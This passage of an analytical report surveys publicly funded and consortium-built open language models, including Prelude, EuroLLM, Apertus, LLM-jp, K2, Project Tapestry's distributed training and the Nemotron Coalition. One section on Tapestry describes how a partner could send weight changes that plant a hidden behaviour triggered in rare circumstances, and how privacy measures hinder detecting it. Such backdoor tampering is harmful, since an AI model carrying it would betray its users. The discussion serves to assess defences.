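The Act requires a summary of the training data, not the data themselves. *Prelude 9B* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Prelude comes with such a summary. OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM have gone well beyond this requirement by publishing datasets, because of their grants and scientific aims. The Act's copyright duty, however, gives builders a reason to prefer text they clearly have permission to use. OpenEuroLLM created MixtureVitae from such text and found that it could match or beat DCLM, a popular dataset with less permissive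 terms. Yet OpenEuroLLM's announcement lists DCLM, but not MixtureVitae, among Prelude's sources.

The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for the number of operations is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. This gives about 5.5 × 10²³ for Prelude and 5.4 × 10²³ for EuroLLM-22B, each roughly a twentieth of the threshold.

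Domyn's choice of architecture may determine whether its open model, EUROPA, exceeds the threshold and has to meet the Act's strictest duties. With 500 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3 × 10²⁵, three times the threshold. However, the competition encouraged a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only some of the weights, and only those count towards *N*. If a tenth of the weights were active at a time, the total would fall to 3 × 10²⁴, below the threshold.

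### Whether consortia deliver late and weak models

The members of a consortium of 20 organisations have different employers and aims, and they must agree on matters that a company's chief engineer could settle quickly. OpenEuroLLM's budget comes to less than €2 million per partner, and even the total is a small fraction of what a leading system costs. On this view, public consortia will spend their money on coordination and produce models that are out of date by the time they are released.

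Hajič, the project's leader, has conceded part of this. Sedlák's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma* links to an earlier interview headlined, in translation, "It's late, everything takes time in the EU, but we'll do it". Hajič also calls building an open model within a large consortium "a challenging task". He replies that the partners met their goals for the first year and that the serious shortage is of computing power. The consortium has also done work that a company racing to release a chatbot would have little reason to do, such as the shared data catalogue and the test models for individual languages.

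The record mostly supports the critics' complaint that OpenEuroLLM was late. In March 2026 the project said it hoped to release a model with 8 billion weights "by next summer". If that meant the summer of 2026, as seems likely, Prelude was at least two months late. It was released nearly two years after the project began and had not been post-trained. EuroLLM had released a larger model, with a post-trained version, a year earlier.

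A shortage of computing power does not explain this gap well, because the two models took almost the same number of operations to train. At typical speeds, Prelude's training run would have needed about a million GPU-hours on Leonardo's A100 chips, about as many as BLOOM's. That is a tenth of the time that EuroHPC awarded in December 2025. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text would take three to four times as long as Prelude, which should still fit within the award, though experiments and failed runs would use some of the remainder. Hajič's complaint therefore seems stronger for the later flagship models than for Prelude.

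The number of partners does not fully explain OpenEuroLLM's slow start, since EuroLLM's authors came from 13 institutions. Two other differences may matter more. EuroLLM scaled up a design it had already used twice, while OpenEuroLLM spent its first year building tools and comparing data mixtures. EuroLLM also had no obligation to provide work for 20 grant recipients. If OpenEuroLLM's 32-billion-parameter model follows quickly, that year of preparation will look more worthwhile.

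Whether these models are weak depends on the task. EuroLLM-22B is a poor choice for writing software but a good one for translating between European languages, which is much closer to its purpose. OpenEuroLLM reports that Prelude ranks among the strongest of the open models it tested in several languages and is broadly competitive with fully open models of its size in English. The consortium ran these tests itself, on a base model, so they are weak evidence of how well a finished assistant would work. Both consortia remain far from the frontier, as could be expected with about 5 × 10²³ training operations each.

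EUROPA takes the opposite approach, with one company leading a few partners to build a much larger model. The organisers had planned to announce a winner in May but were late, which was not Domyn's fault. European governments are also preparing to spend more. In December 2026 they agreed to set up the European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture that will start with over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. This is still short of the "CERN for AI" that some researchers have proposed. EUROPA's model is due in the same year that the lab is expected to open. EUROPA will be the first of these projects large enough to test whether the others were held back by a lack of money and of a single leader.

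## Apertus and other open models built within one country

Apertus is a family of fully open language models from Switzerland. ETH Zurich and EPFL, the country's two federal universities of technology, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The team published the weights, the training code, scripts for rebuilding the training data, and intermediate checkpoints.

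Apertus is a national programme because it uses public money and a public supercomputer. It is also a consortium, since ETH Zurich and EPFL are separate institutions. Far fewer people have to agree than in OpenEuroLLM. Three researchers lead the project, and CSCS, which is part of ETH Zurich, runs the supercomputer used to train the models.

### Training on one supercomputer

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), the project's technical report, describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, each trained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. The web text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of the training data is in languages other than English. Post-training covered only 149 languages and the tests covered 94, so the report does not show how well Apertus writes in most of the 1,811.

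Training the 70-billion-weight model took about 6 million chip-hours on up to 4,096 chips of Alps, CSCS's supercomputer in Lugano. It required 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly twelve times as many as Prelude or EuroLLM-22B and about two-thirds of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Late in the run, the team switched to a more compact 8-bit number format, which made training 26 per cent faster. After about 300 billion tokens in this format, the model's errors rose sharply, and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and the old format.

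In *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026), Sanders and Schneier report an estimate from Imanol Schlag, one of the project's three leaders, that experiments brought the total to perhaps 10 million chip-hours. They estimate that this computing would cost $36 million to $100 million at commercial prices. About 20 researchers worked mainly on Apertus for six months, and some 80 others contributed.

The Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus, receives 10 million chip-hours a year on Alps. OpenEuroLLM's award was about the same size but came later in the project and was spread over four machines. Apertus is therefore some evidence that an academic team can build a fairly large model quickly if it gets its machine time early and in one place.

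### Applying opt-outs to old web pages

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages not to visit. Developers who respect these files usually follow the version in force when a crawler visited. If an owner blocked AI crawlers in 2024, the site's pages crawled in 2018 would therefore still be in the training data.

The Apertus team applied website owners' wishes as of January 2025 to all its web text, which went back to 2013. It ranked websites by how much text they contributed to two large public datasets, then took the top million English and the top million non-English domains. For each site it could reach, it fetched the robots.txt file and looked for rules aimed at AI crawlers. It then deleted the blocked material from every earlier crawl, which removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the non-English tokens.

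The team treated a missing robots.txt file as permission and did not check smaller sites outside the two lists. If owners opted out after January 2025, their choice did not affect the first version. Sanders and Schneier also point out that the project doesn't appear likely to pay the people whose work it uses, while companies have begun to buy licences for some of their training data.

### Reducing verbatim memorisation

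A model that has seen a passage many times may reproduce it word for word, which can infringe copyright or expose private information. In ordinary pretraining, the model tries to predict every token and learns from each mistake. The Apertus team left out about 2 per cent of the tokens, using a method called goldfish loss. Its software computed a number from the 50 tokens before each token and used that number to decide whether to leave the token out. Identical copies of a passage therefore lose the same tokens every time, and the model gets no direct practice at filling those gaps. The quantity that training minimises becomes

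$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $P_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $x_i$ after reading the tokens before it, and $L$ is the length of the text. $G_i$ is 0 for a token that the software leaves out and 1 for any other, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens that count.

To test the method, the team planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, in the training text between 1 and 128 times. It then gave the model the start of each passage and measured how much the next 500 tokens overlapped with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ordinary random sampling, repetition had almost no effect on the larger model, which scored 0.180 on passages it had seen 128 times and 0.175 on passages the team had not planted.

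Of 10,672 test passages, 22 were exceptions that scored 0.7 or more, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. Copies of these works appear across the web in different layouts. An extra line break changes the number the software computes, so the model can learn from one copy the tokens it missed in another. The protection is probably weakest for the texts people copy most often, which could include song lyrics and popular news stories.

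### Who made the decisions

Schlag, of ETH Zurich, leads the project with Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut, both professors at EPFL. The technical report presents the design, data and post-training as the research team's choices. CSCS granted the machine time, and its engineers spent months making the software run reliably on Alps. CSCS and the ETH Board, which supervises the two universities, funded the work, according to the launch announcement published by Swisscom (2025).

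The Swiss state could stop future versions of Apertus by withholding money or computing time, but it does not direct the research. Sanders and Schneier found that the project is largely independent of Swiss political institutions by design, because the scientists don't want to give up authority over it. They note that citizens have less say in Apertus than they might expect to have in a public water or electricity company.

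The team also wrote the charter of Swiss values that shaped the model's answers on controversial subjects. It has eleven articles on principles such as personal autonomy and sustainability. In a survey of about 140 Swiss residents, average agreement with the principles was 97 per cent. That is weak evidence of public consent, since the sample was small and few people object to such principles in the abstract. During post-training, the team used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score how well Apertus's answers followed the charter.

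Swisscom, the majority state-owned Swiss telecommunications company, is a strategic partner of the Swiss AI Initiative and offered access to Apertus in Switzerland from the day of its release. The technical report acknowledges Swisscom but lists none of its staff as contributors, so the company seems to have been more a distributor of Apertus than a builder.

### What users agree to

Apertus, like Prelude, is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use. People who download it from Hugging Face also accept an acceptable-use policy. *Apertus*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, quotes some of the policy's terms, which require users to protect ETH Zurich and EPFL against third-party claims arising from their use of the model and to take legal responsibility for any personal data they process with it.

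In the policy, the developers also promise a filter that removes from the model's output any personal details that people have asked to have deleted. They strongly advise users to download a new copy of it every six months. In July 2026, ten months after the launch, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-70B-2509* page still offered no filter.

One commenter in the forum thread thinks the duty to cover claims against the universities could count as an extra restriction, which would undermine the claim that the model is open source. Another argues that the policy binds only those who accept it. On that reading, someone who downloads Apertus can pass it on under Apache 2.0 alone, and the next user has no further duty to the universities. If so, the policy is easier to avoid than BLOOM's thirteen restrictions, which every distributor must pass on.

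### The Public AI Inference Utility

Supercomputing centres run queued research jobs and are not set up to answer the public's questions at any hour. Outside Switzerland, the project left that work to the Public AI Inference Utility. The non-profit Metagov runs this service, and Sanders and Schneier name the Center for Cultural Innovation, Mozilla and the Future of Life Institute as funders.

Users can reach Public AI's service through a chat page, and developers can connect their own software to it. According to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025), the system sends each request to one of several donated clusters, regardless of which country the cluster is in. By default, the service does not share users' conversations or train models on them.

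For its first month, the service had more than 115,000 chip-hours on 20 clusters in at least five countries, equivalent to about 160 chips running continuously, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). The main donors were three cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Exoscale and Cudo Compute) and three public bodies (CSCS, AI Singapore and Australia's National Computational Infrastructure). Public AI also lists the German supercomputing centre at Jülich. It counted more than 15,000 users in the first week.

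Each donor, including CSCS, can withdraw only its own chips, and the others can then take over its share of the requests if they have room. Public AI manages the routing, so it could drop Apertus or close the service. The most likely cause of a shutdown is probably a lack of money, because free access depends on donated computing time. Public AI has considered advertising, subscriptions and government contributions. LM Studio, which makes software for running models on personal computers, warns users that the service does not guarantee availability.

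Users who lost the service could pay another hosting company or run the weights themselves. At full precision, the 8-billion-weight model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good personal computer has. The larger model needs about 140 gigabytes, which is more than most current chips have, so it usually has to run on several. Users in Switzerland can go to Swisscom, and academics there have had a separate service from CSCS since July 2026.

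Whoever runs a copy of Apertus also has to decide what to block. Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not try to make the model resist users who trick it into harmful answers, partly because anyone with the weights can train such safeguards away. They expect operators to add their own filters. EPFL's Tanya Petersen writes in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* that the university neither operates the chatbot nor manages its users' data.

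### Apertus 1.5 and use in 2026

The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, after aiming for a spring release. It had continued training the original models, using 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller one and 2 trillion for the larger (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). The new versions accept images and audio and can handle about 262,000 tokens at once, four times as many as before. An optional mode in which the model reasons before answering raised the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points.

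The formula in the previous section gives a total of about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations for the larger model, which is below the AI Act's threshold. Apertus 2.0, due in 2027, could exceed the threshold because the team intends to train at a larger scale.

Users download Apertus 1.5 through a page that records their agreement to the acceptable-use policy and lets the team send updates to people who deploy the model. GPT-NL's builders control access to their weights for a similar reason, but they also charge for them.

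Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026, as Ibrahim reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026). Automated systems and repeat visitors can inflate such counts. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's user community, knew of at least 70 deployments and more than 100 derivative models, which is better evidence of use but gives little indication of how many people rely on them.

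The canton of Ticino translates administrative documents with a version of the 8-billion-weight Apertus model that a local company, Artificialy, trained further for the purpose (EPFL, *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*). The canton's migration office handles personal papers in many languages and has good reason not to send them to a commercial service. CSCS (2026) also describes a Basel news site, Bajour, whose journalists use Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions.

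Other companies have been more cautious. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus in a tool that answers questions about the city. It told Ibrahim that version 1.5 follows instructions better than the first version but is still worse than commercial models at limiting its answers to what the sources support. Liip had not used it for any client. Even Artificialy, which sells work based on Apertus, considers it weaker than other open-weight models at multi-step tasks, and estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch.

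When the weights are public, the developers also learn little about how people use the model. In September 2026 they announced a partnership with Proton, a Swiss company that runs an assistant called Lumo. Lumo users can volunteer feedback for improving Apertus, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

### Japan, the United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore

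Japan's LLM-jp is organised more like BigScience. The National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo started it in 2023 and coordinates researchers from many universities and companies, with support from the Japanese government. In 2024 LLM-jp released a model with 172 billion weights, more than twice as many as Apertus, and it publishes its training data and code. The institute sets the terms of release but, like the Swiss team, cannot recall copies people have saved.

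K2, which is unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi models, comes from MBZUAI, a university that the government of Abu Dhabi founded. The university developed the first K2, with 65 billion weights, with American companies, and published it in 2024 with its data, code and checkpoints. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared its chat version with the first Apertus:

| Test | Apertus, 70 billion weights | K2-Chat, 65 billion weights |
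|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, English (MMLU) | 69.6 | 65.7 |
| General knowledge, 15 languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.7 | 49.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.6 | 84.8 |
| Coding, best of ten attempts (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 87.7 |

Apertus's biggest lead is in the multilingual test, as its builders intended. K2 does better than Apertus in coding and mathematics, which shows that a fully open model of this size could already be stronger in those subjects.

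India's government funds BharatGen, a group of academic institutions led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, to build models for Indian languages. BharatGen has released the weights of models including Param-1, which has 2.9 billion parameters and works in Hindi and English, but it has been less open than the Swiss about its training data. It also takes part in joint training with foreign organisations. South Korea's programme instead has companies compete to build open models.

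Singapore's SEA-LION began with small models trained from scratch, then switched to adapting models from Google and Alibaba, whose training data are secret. In 2026 it added a version based on Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model, and that few models allow this. Teo also acknowledged that a fully open developer has to do without some data and ends up with a less capable model.

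## Project Tapestry and the Nemotron Coalition

Project Tapestry and the Nemotron Coalition are international consortia that began about a month apart in the spring of 2026. Each plans to build a large base model, publish it and let its members adapt it. The non-profit AI Alliance runs Tapestry, in which partners train on their own computers with their own data and send back only changes to the weights. In the Nemotron Coalition, eight AI companies contribute to a model trained on the chipmaker Nvidia's cloud service.

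BLOOM, Prelude and Apertus were each trained on a single supercomputer, whose operator could have stopped the training. Tapestry's founders want to avoid depending on such an operator. The Nemotron Coalition's members accept that dependence, presumably because Nvidia can offer them more chips than a university or ministry could.

### Why the AI Alliance started Tapestry

The AI Alliance has more than 200 member organisations, including IBM, Meta and Hugging Face. It announced Tapestry in April 2026, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, became its chief science adviser. In May about 30 researchers and technical leaders met in Paris to plan the work, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry Workshop Report* (2026).

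LeCun complains that open weights let people use a model without giving them any say in how it is made. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) quotes him as saying that most of the world downloads the result and "almost no one shapes the process". The many government projects that adapt Llama or Qwen are in this position.

The founders also argue that the leading companies have already trained on most of the public web, and that much of the remaining data is in national archives, laboratories and company records. Its owners often cannot hand it over for legal or commercial reasons. If a consortium could train a model where the data is held, the founders think it might build a better one than any single company can. They also think it has to, because people will not use a locally controlled model that is much worse than a foreign one.

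Nobody has yet shown that such data would make a model better than the frontier ones. Ronnie Falcon of OpenMined, a Tapestry partner and non-profit that builds privacy software, told a meeting in New York in June that AI should look up content when needed instead of absorbing it during training. That would let the owners control each use and withdraw permission later. The AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline* also records that Kaushik Bhatta, who recruits partners for the Alliance, cited the suspension of access to Anthropic's Fable as a reason for institutions to own their infrastructure.

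### How partners train the shared model

The founders call the design "N+1", meaning one shared base model plus a separate model for each partner. It works as a repeating cycle.

1. A central coordinator gives every partner the same copy of the base model.
2. Each partner trains the whole model further on its own data, for hundreds or thousands of steps.
3. Each partner sends back the difference between the weights it received and the weights it ended up with.
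4. The coordinator reviews these changes, rejects poor ones and merges the rest into a new base.
5. The coordinator sends out the new base, and the cycle starts again.

A partner can make its own derivative of the current base model at any point. It might train the derivative on confidential records, adjust it to local law and keep it private.

Some data would still go to the centre. Participants at the Paris workshop discussed four arrangements: data that anyone can share, data that the consortium can train on but not pass on, data that stay with the partner, which sends weight changes instead, and data that a partner uses only in its own derivative. The AI Alliance also said in June that the base model would be "developed centrally" before partners train it further, so the centre would do more than combine partners' work.

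The cycle resembles federated learning, which Google has used to improve the keyboard on Android phones without collecting what people type. Project Tapestry (2026) calls its method consortium training and distinguishes it from federated learning by the number and size of the participants. Federated learning can involve millions of phones with a little data each. In the slides for *Consortium Training*, Wampler (2026), one of Tapestry's lead architects, expects tens of sites with large datasets.

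Each site has to train the entire model, which limits who can take part. Project Tapestry objects that only organisations with budgets above $200 million can afford to build leading models in the usual way. Its method would let several institutions share the data and training steps, but each would still need enough chips to hold and train the model. A national computing centre could do this with a model the size of Apertus. A university department or a small country's language institute probably could not, and would have to contribute data instead.

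### How DiLoCo reduces network traffic

In ordinary training, each step produces a small correction for every weight, called a gradient. The chips combine their gradients before they start the next step, so developers usually put the chips in one building with very fast connections. Tapestry builds on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. DiLoCo lets groups of chips train separately for many steps before they combine their results.

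Let $w$ be the shared weights at the start of a round and $w_k$ the weights that site $k$ has at the end of it. The site's local change is

$$d_k = w - w_k$$

and the coordinator calculates the new shared weights as

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - h \sum_k a_k d_k$$

where $a_k$ is the share of influence given to site $k$. The shares add up to 1. The number $h$ sets how far the coordinator moves towards the sites' combined result. The original method also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, which this version leaves out.

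Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0.50. Training raises it to 0.80 at site A and lowers it to 0.40 at site B. The local changes, calculated as the starting weight minus the trained weight, are −0.30 and 0.10. If both sites have equal influence, the weighted average of these changes is −0.10. With $h$ = 1, the new shared weight is 0.60, the average of 0.80 and 0.40. With $h$ = 0.5, the shared weight moves only half as far, to 0.55.

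If site A has three times as much data and the coordinator gives it three-quarters of the influence, the weighted average becomes −0.20, and with $h$ = 1 the new weight is 0.70. The shared model has moved towards A, although neither site has changed its training. In a real run the same choice affects billions of weights, so whoever sets the shares has a good deal of power over the model.

The saving in traffic is large. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, so at every merge a site sends 14 gigabytes of changes and receives the same amount of new weights.

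| | Merge after every step | Merge every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic per site over 500 steps | 14,000 gigabytes | 28 gigabytes |
| Transfer time at 1 gigabit per second | About 31 hours | Under 4 minutes |

If 500 steps take an hour to compute, a site that merges after every step spends nearly all its time waiting for the network, while a site that merges once in those 500 steps waits a few minutes. Merging less often makes it practical to train over ordinary long-distance connections, but the advantage shrinks as models grow. With 500 billion weights, the size planned for EUROPA, a single merge would take more than four hours on the same connection.

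Others have already trained models over long distances. Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, reproduced DiLoCo across three countries on two continents, with models of up to about a billion weights, and kept its chips busy 90 to 95 per cent of the time. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a newer version from DeepMind that copes better with failing hardware. The AI Alliance accepts that training across data centres is established. It hopes to add training across institutions with different employers, laws and machines, with no single authority over the run.

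### What Milestone Zero found

Tapestry completed its first experiments, called Milestone Zero, on 1 September 2026. The four sites were the government-funded Indian group BharatGen, Monash University in Australia, and one site each in Sydney and Virginia. In two proofs of concept, they trained and tuned shared models while exchanging only weights and keeping all training data local. The next stage is to move "from two nodes to many", so each run probably connected just two sites.

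The experiments tested the method and were not meant to produce a useful model. The AI Alliance reported four findings, most of which make the project look harder than it did at launch.

**With the same total amount of training, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse.** The AI Alliance's summary does not name the measure, so it is hard to know how serious this is, and one comparison is not enough to tell where the decline would level off. The result probably worsened because the sites' models drift apart between merges. In the example above, each site's value suited its own data, but the merged value of 0.60 may suit neither. Sites with very different text, such as Indian and Australian collections, would probably drift further apart than two data centres that share one company's dataset.

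At its launch, the Alliance said that federated development could "match synchronous baselines", meaning ordinary training in one place. Milestone Zero does not disprove this, because more frequent merging might close the gap. Merging twice as often would add only a few minutes of transfer per hour for a model with 7 billion weights, but it would be a much greater burden for the frontier-sized model that is Tapestry's eventual goal.

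**Unequal hardware limited how much the sites benefited from each other's training.** The Indian site had more chips and a better network than the Australian one. It finished its data first, after merging only a couple of updates from its partner, so it gained little from the exchange. A coordinator could make fast sites wait for slow ones, but the fast sites' chips would then stand idle, and their owners might see less reason to take part.

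**Training continued when a site dropped out.** The remaining site carried on from the latest update it had, and no site waited for another beyond a set time. Of the results, this one best supports Tapestry's political aims, because it means a partner cannot stop the others by disconnecting its machines. The test covered lost connections, though, and did not show what would happen if a coordinator refused to merge a partner's work.

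The team continued pretraining a model on culturally grounded text. The model's answers to values surveys changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. For example, a model might agree more strongly on a questionnaire that children should obey their parents, but still give the same advice as before to someone whose parents oppose their marriage.

Project Tapestry had asked volunteers to help build a test based on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places countries according to how their people answer values surveys. The project also ran a second check and published the disappointing result, though a team relying on the first test alone could easily have announced a success.

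The finding matters because cultural alignment is one of the main things Tapestry offers its partners. In June the AI Alliance reported progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture, and named Vietnam as one of the clearest cases for the project. If a model's behaviour depends mostly on post-training, Vietnam might get what it wants by post-training any good open-weight model, without a consortium. The next stage is supposed to close the gap between survey answers and behaviour, and its results should help settle this.

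### The roadmap and progress since September

The AI Alliance's roadmap makes each stage depend on technical results, commitments from partners, and the availability of chips, data and money.

| Date | What the AI Alliance planned |
|---|---|
| June 2026 | Memoranda of understanding, first sponsors, demonstrations and a steering committee |
| September 2026 | Software for training across many sites, a first legal and data framework, and initial governance |
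| End of 2026 | A small base model trained from scratch, and the first derivatives |
| First half of 2027 | Use by industry and governments, and larger training runs |
| Summer 2027 or later | An attempt at a frontier-scale model |

The Alliance lists the June stage as completed on 1 September and the September stage as still under way. Milestone One, which runs from September to November, covers some of the same work: expanding beyond two sites and turning a draft set of data requirements into a framework "that partners can sign on to". By the start of September, the project had shown that its software could connect sites in different countries but had not yet built a working consortium around it.

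Recruitment has gone better. BharatGen agreed in June to lead India's part. Besides Monash University in Australia, the early members are Flower Labs (which makes software for federated learning), the AI company Aitomatic and Stony Brook University in New York. OpenMined, Common Crawl (whose archive of web pages many developers train on) and the GSMA (which represents mobile network operators) joined for Milestone One. India Education Diary's *Monash joins global alliance to advance sovereign and trustworthy AI* (2026) covered Monash's participation in October.

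The AI Alliance also announced closer collaboration with Vietnam and India on 5 October. It had not announced a base model in its headlines by 5 November, which left less than two months to meet the year-end target. A small model would not take long to train if the sites and data were ready, so a modest release on time is still possible.

Funding and computing capacity are the bigger obstacles to the later stages. *A vibrant, competitive, open AI industry*, from the AI Alliance's trade association, sets campaign targets of more than $100 million and 10,000 chip-years of donated infrastructure. Those chip-years equal about 88 million chip-hours, nearly nine times OpenEuroLLM's award. But the targets cover the Alliance's whole programme and are not commitments to Tapestry.

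### Whether the architecture prevents capture

Christopher Nguyễn, Tapestry's chief architect, calls it "capture" when a partner invests in a shared project and then loses the benefit because someone else changes their strategy. Nguyễn wants to prevent this "through the architecture and not just policy". In June, the AI Alliance made it the project's guiding principle that trust alone is not enough and that sovereignty "must be protected by architecture".

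The architecture does give a partner an important protection that a contract could not. If the coordinator later changes its rules, goes bankrupt or receives an order from a foreign court, it still cannot reach data that never left the partner's computers. The partner also has its own chips and a recent copy of the base model, so it can continue working if the consortium breaks up.

However, that second protection comes mostly from holding the weights rather than from training at several sites, so anyone who has downloaded Apertus has it too. Downloading a model does not give anyone influence over the next version, and in Tapestry that influence depends on decisions at the centre.

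#### Who approves merges

The coordinator decides which changes enter the shared model and how much each one counts. Project Tapestry's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC*, a small demonstration program, includes two safeguards. A quality floor rejects contributions below a set standard, and a cap limits any one participant's influence. In the example above, a cap of 60 per cent on site A would reduce the new weight from 0.70 to 0.64.

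Someone has to choose the numbers for both safeguards. If the quality test consists mostly of English questions, a site that improves the model's Marathi might fail it. A cap works only if the participants are independent, since a government with three institutes in the consortium could have three times the allowance. The demonstration's developers acknowledge that it lacks governance fit for real use.

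The open questions in Project Tapestry's *Base Model Training Work Group* include who decides how often sites contribute and how to weight contributions without helping one party take control. The question of frequency looks more important after Milestone Zero, because a rule that suits fast sites could leave slow ones with little influence.

Dean Wampler, the architecture co-lead, told the Paris workshop that algorithmic safeguards would not be enough. Wampler proposed borrowing from open-source software, where a few trusted maintainers review each proposed change, keep a history and can undo mistakes. Changes to a model are harder to review than changes to code because nobody can read through a change to 7 billion weights line by line. Reviewers have to test the resulting model and guess how it will behave in cases they have not tested.

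The maintainers' employers also matter. Wampler works for IBM, as does Anthony Annunziata, who chairs the AI Alliance. Nguyễn is chief executive of Aitomatic, a member of the consortium. There is no sign that any of them has misused their position, and new projects usually depend on the people who started them. But a partner worried about capture would want to know how to replace them.

#### The AI Alliance's boards and committees

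The AI Alliance consists of two linked American non-profits, a charity and a trade association. Each has a board that controls money, contracts and legal matters. A steering committee oversees strategy across all the projects, and project leaders make the daily decisions. The rules require project leaders to be open about who they are, how they make decisions, and where their code, data and funding come from.

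Companies pay to join the trade association. A platinum member gets a seat on its policy steering committee, and a gold member can vote for that committee. Taking part in Tapestry does not depend on membership; prospective partners sign a separate letter of intent. CDO Magazine reported at the launch that a global board would govern Tapestry.

Project Tapestry develops its governance rules alongside its code. Its *Tapestry Repo Guide* tells contributors to treat the governance documents, which include an anti-capture principle, as "load-bearing design constraints". A board with members from several countries would still have to apply that principle when a large sponsor disagreed with a small one, so sovereignty in Tapestry depends partly on policy and trust.

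#### Who owns the base model

Tapestry plans to start with an existing open-weight model, whose original developer will have set the licence. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical website describes a later move to "consortium-owned base models", once the project has enough computing power, data and experience.

The Alliance's general rules apply the Apache 2.0 licence to the weights of models it manages itself, though its boards can grant exceptions. The rules also let contributors keep ownership of their work while giving everyone a licence to use it. If Tapestry follows these rules, no partner could take the base model away from the others, and outsiders could also download it. Wampler also assumes in the slides that "other users" will be able to adapt the shared models.

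The AI Alliance promises contributors access to improved base models and the right to make derivatives, but Apache 2.0 would give everyone both. A country could therefore contribute nothing, wait and download the result. Contributors would still gain from having their own data represented and from a voice in decisions. Whether that is worth the cost of a large cluster will depend on how much their data change the model, and Milestone Zero's results on culture are not encouraging.

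#### What a departing partner keeps

A partner that leaves keeps its data, computers and derivative models, along with any copies of the base it has received. It loses its say in later versions. It also loses access to any improvements the others make, unless they publish them.

Removing a departing partner's contribution from the shared model is harder. Wampler has proposed keeping a versioned record so that the project can reverse individual changes. This is simple immediately after a merge. A year later, every other site will have trained on top of the partner's changes, and subtracting them would not remove their influence on that later training. The project might have to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the rounds that followed. Hector Liu, who works on the K2 models in Abu Dhabi, told the Paris workshop that institutions might one day need to remove a dataset's influence,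 and that developers can do so only if they can trace each checkpoint to its data.

If the consortium replaces the base model, each partner that stays has to redo at least some of the training behind its derivative or remain on the old version. The base model work group is therefore looking for a starting model that the project can replace, and another group is studying how partners could transfer their work.

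### Whether weight changes can leak data or carry tampering

Training data can leak even when they are kept local, because a change to a model's weights carries some trace of the text that caused it. Project Tapestry cites 2019 research in which Zhu and colleagues reconstructed training examples from the gradients of single steps. The project argues that changes accumulated over hundreds or thousands of steps are safer, because they dilute the signal from any one example.

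That argument is plausible for a sentence that appears once, but weaker for a document that appears many times in a small dataset. The finished model can also leak private data, whatever the coordinator does with the individual changes. Users could prompt the shared base, or a published derivative, until it repeats a private passage. At the New York meeting, Wampler named memorised private data as one of the hard parts of the project.

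The project's security group plans to analyse leakage and consider known defences. One is differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise during training to limit what the model can reveal about any one example, but usually lowers the model's quality somewhat. Another is secure aggregation, which lets a coordinator see the sum of all the changes but not the changes from each site. A hospital network would probably want at least one of these before it let a model train on patient records.

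A site could also tamper with the model by sending a change that weakens it, or one that leaves its ordinary performance intact but adds an unwanted behaviour in rare circumstances. The quality floor should catch the first kind of change but could easily miss the second. Capping each site's influence limits the damage, and a record of past changes helps investigators find the source. But because the training data stay private, reviewers cannot check whether a strange change came from unusual text or bad intent.

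Defences against the two risks can conflict. A coordinator that uses secure aggregation to protect each site's data cannot easily inspect each site's contribution for tampering. Tapestry will have to judge how much its partners trust the coordinator and one another, and those levels of trust could differ between a group of universities and a group of rival states.

### What the Nemotron Coalition's members contribute

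Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition on 16 March 2026 at its annual conference in San José. Nemotron is Nvidia's family of open models, and the coalition's first model will be the basis of the family's fourth generation. Nvidia (2026) listed eight founding members and what it expected from each.

| Member | Main business | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | French developer of language models | Builds the base model with Nvidia |
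| Black Forest Labs | Image generation | Skills in combining text, images and video |
| Cursor | Software for writing code with AI | Performance requirements and test data |
| LangChain | Tools for building AI agents | Reliable tool use and long tasks |
| Perplexity | AI search | Experience of building fast, widely used systems |
| Reflection AI | American developer of open models | Work on dependable open systems |
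| Sarvam AI | Indian developer of language models | Indian languages and voice |
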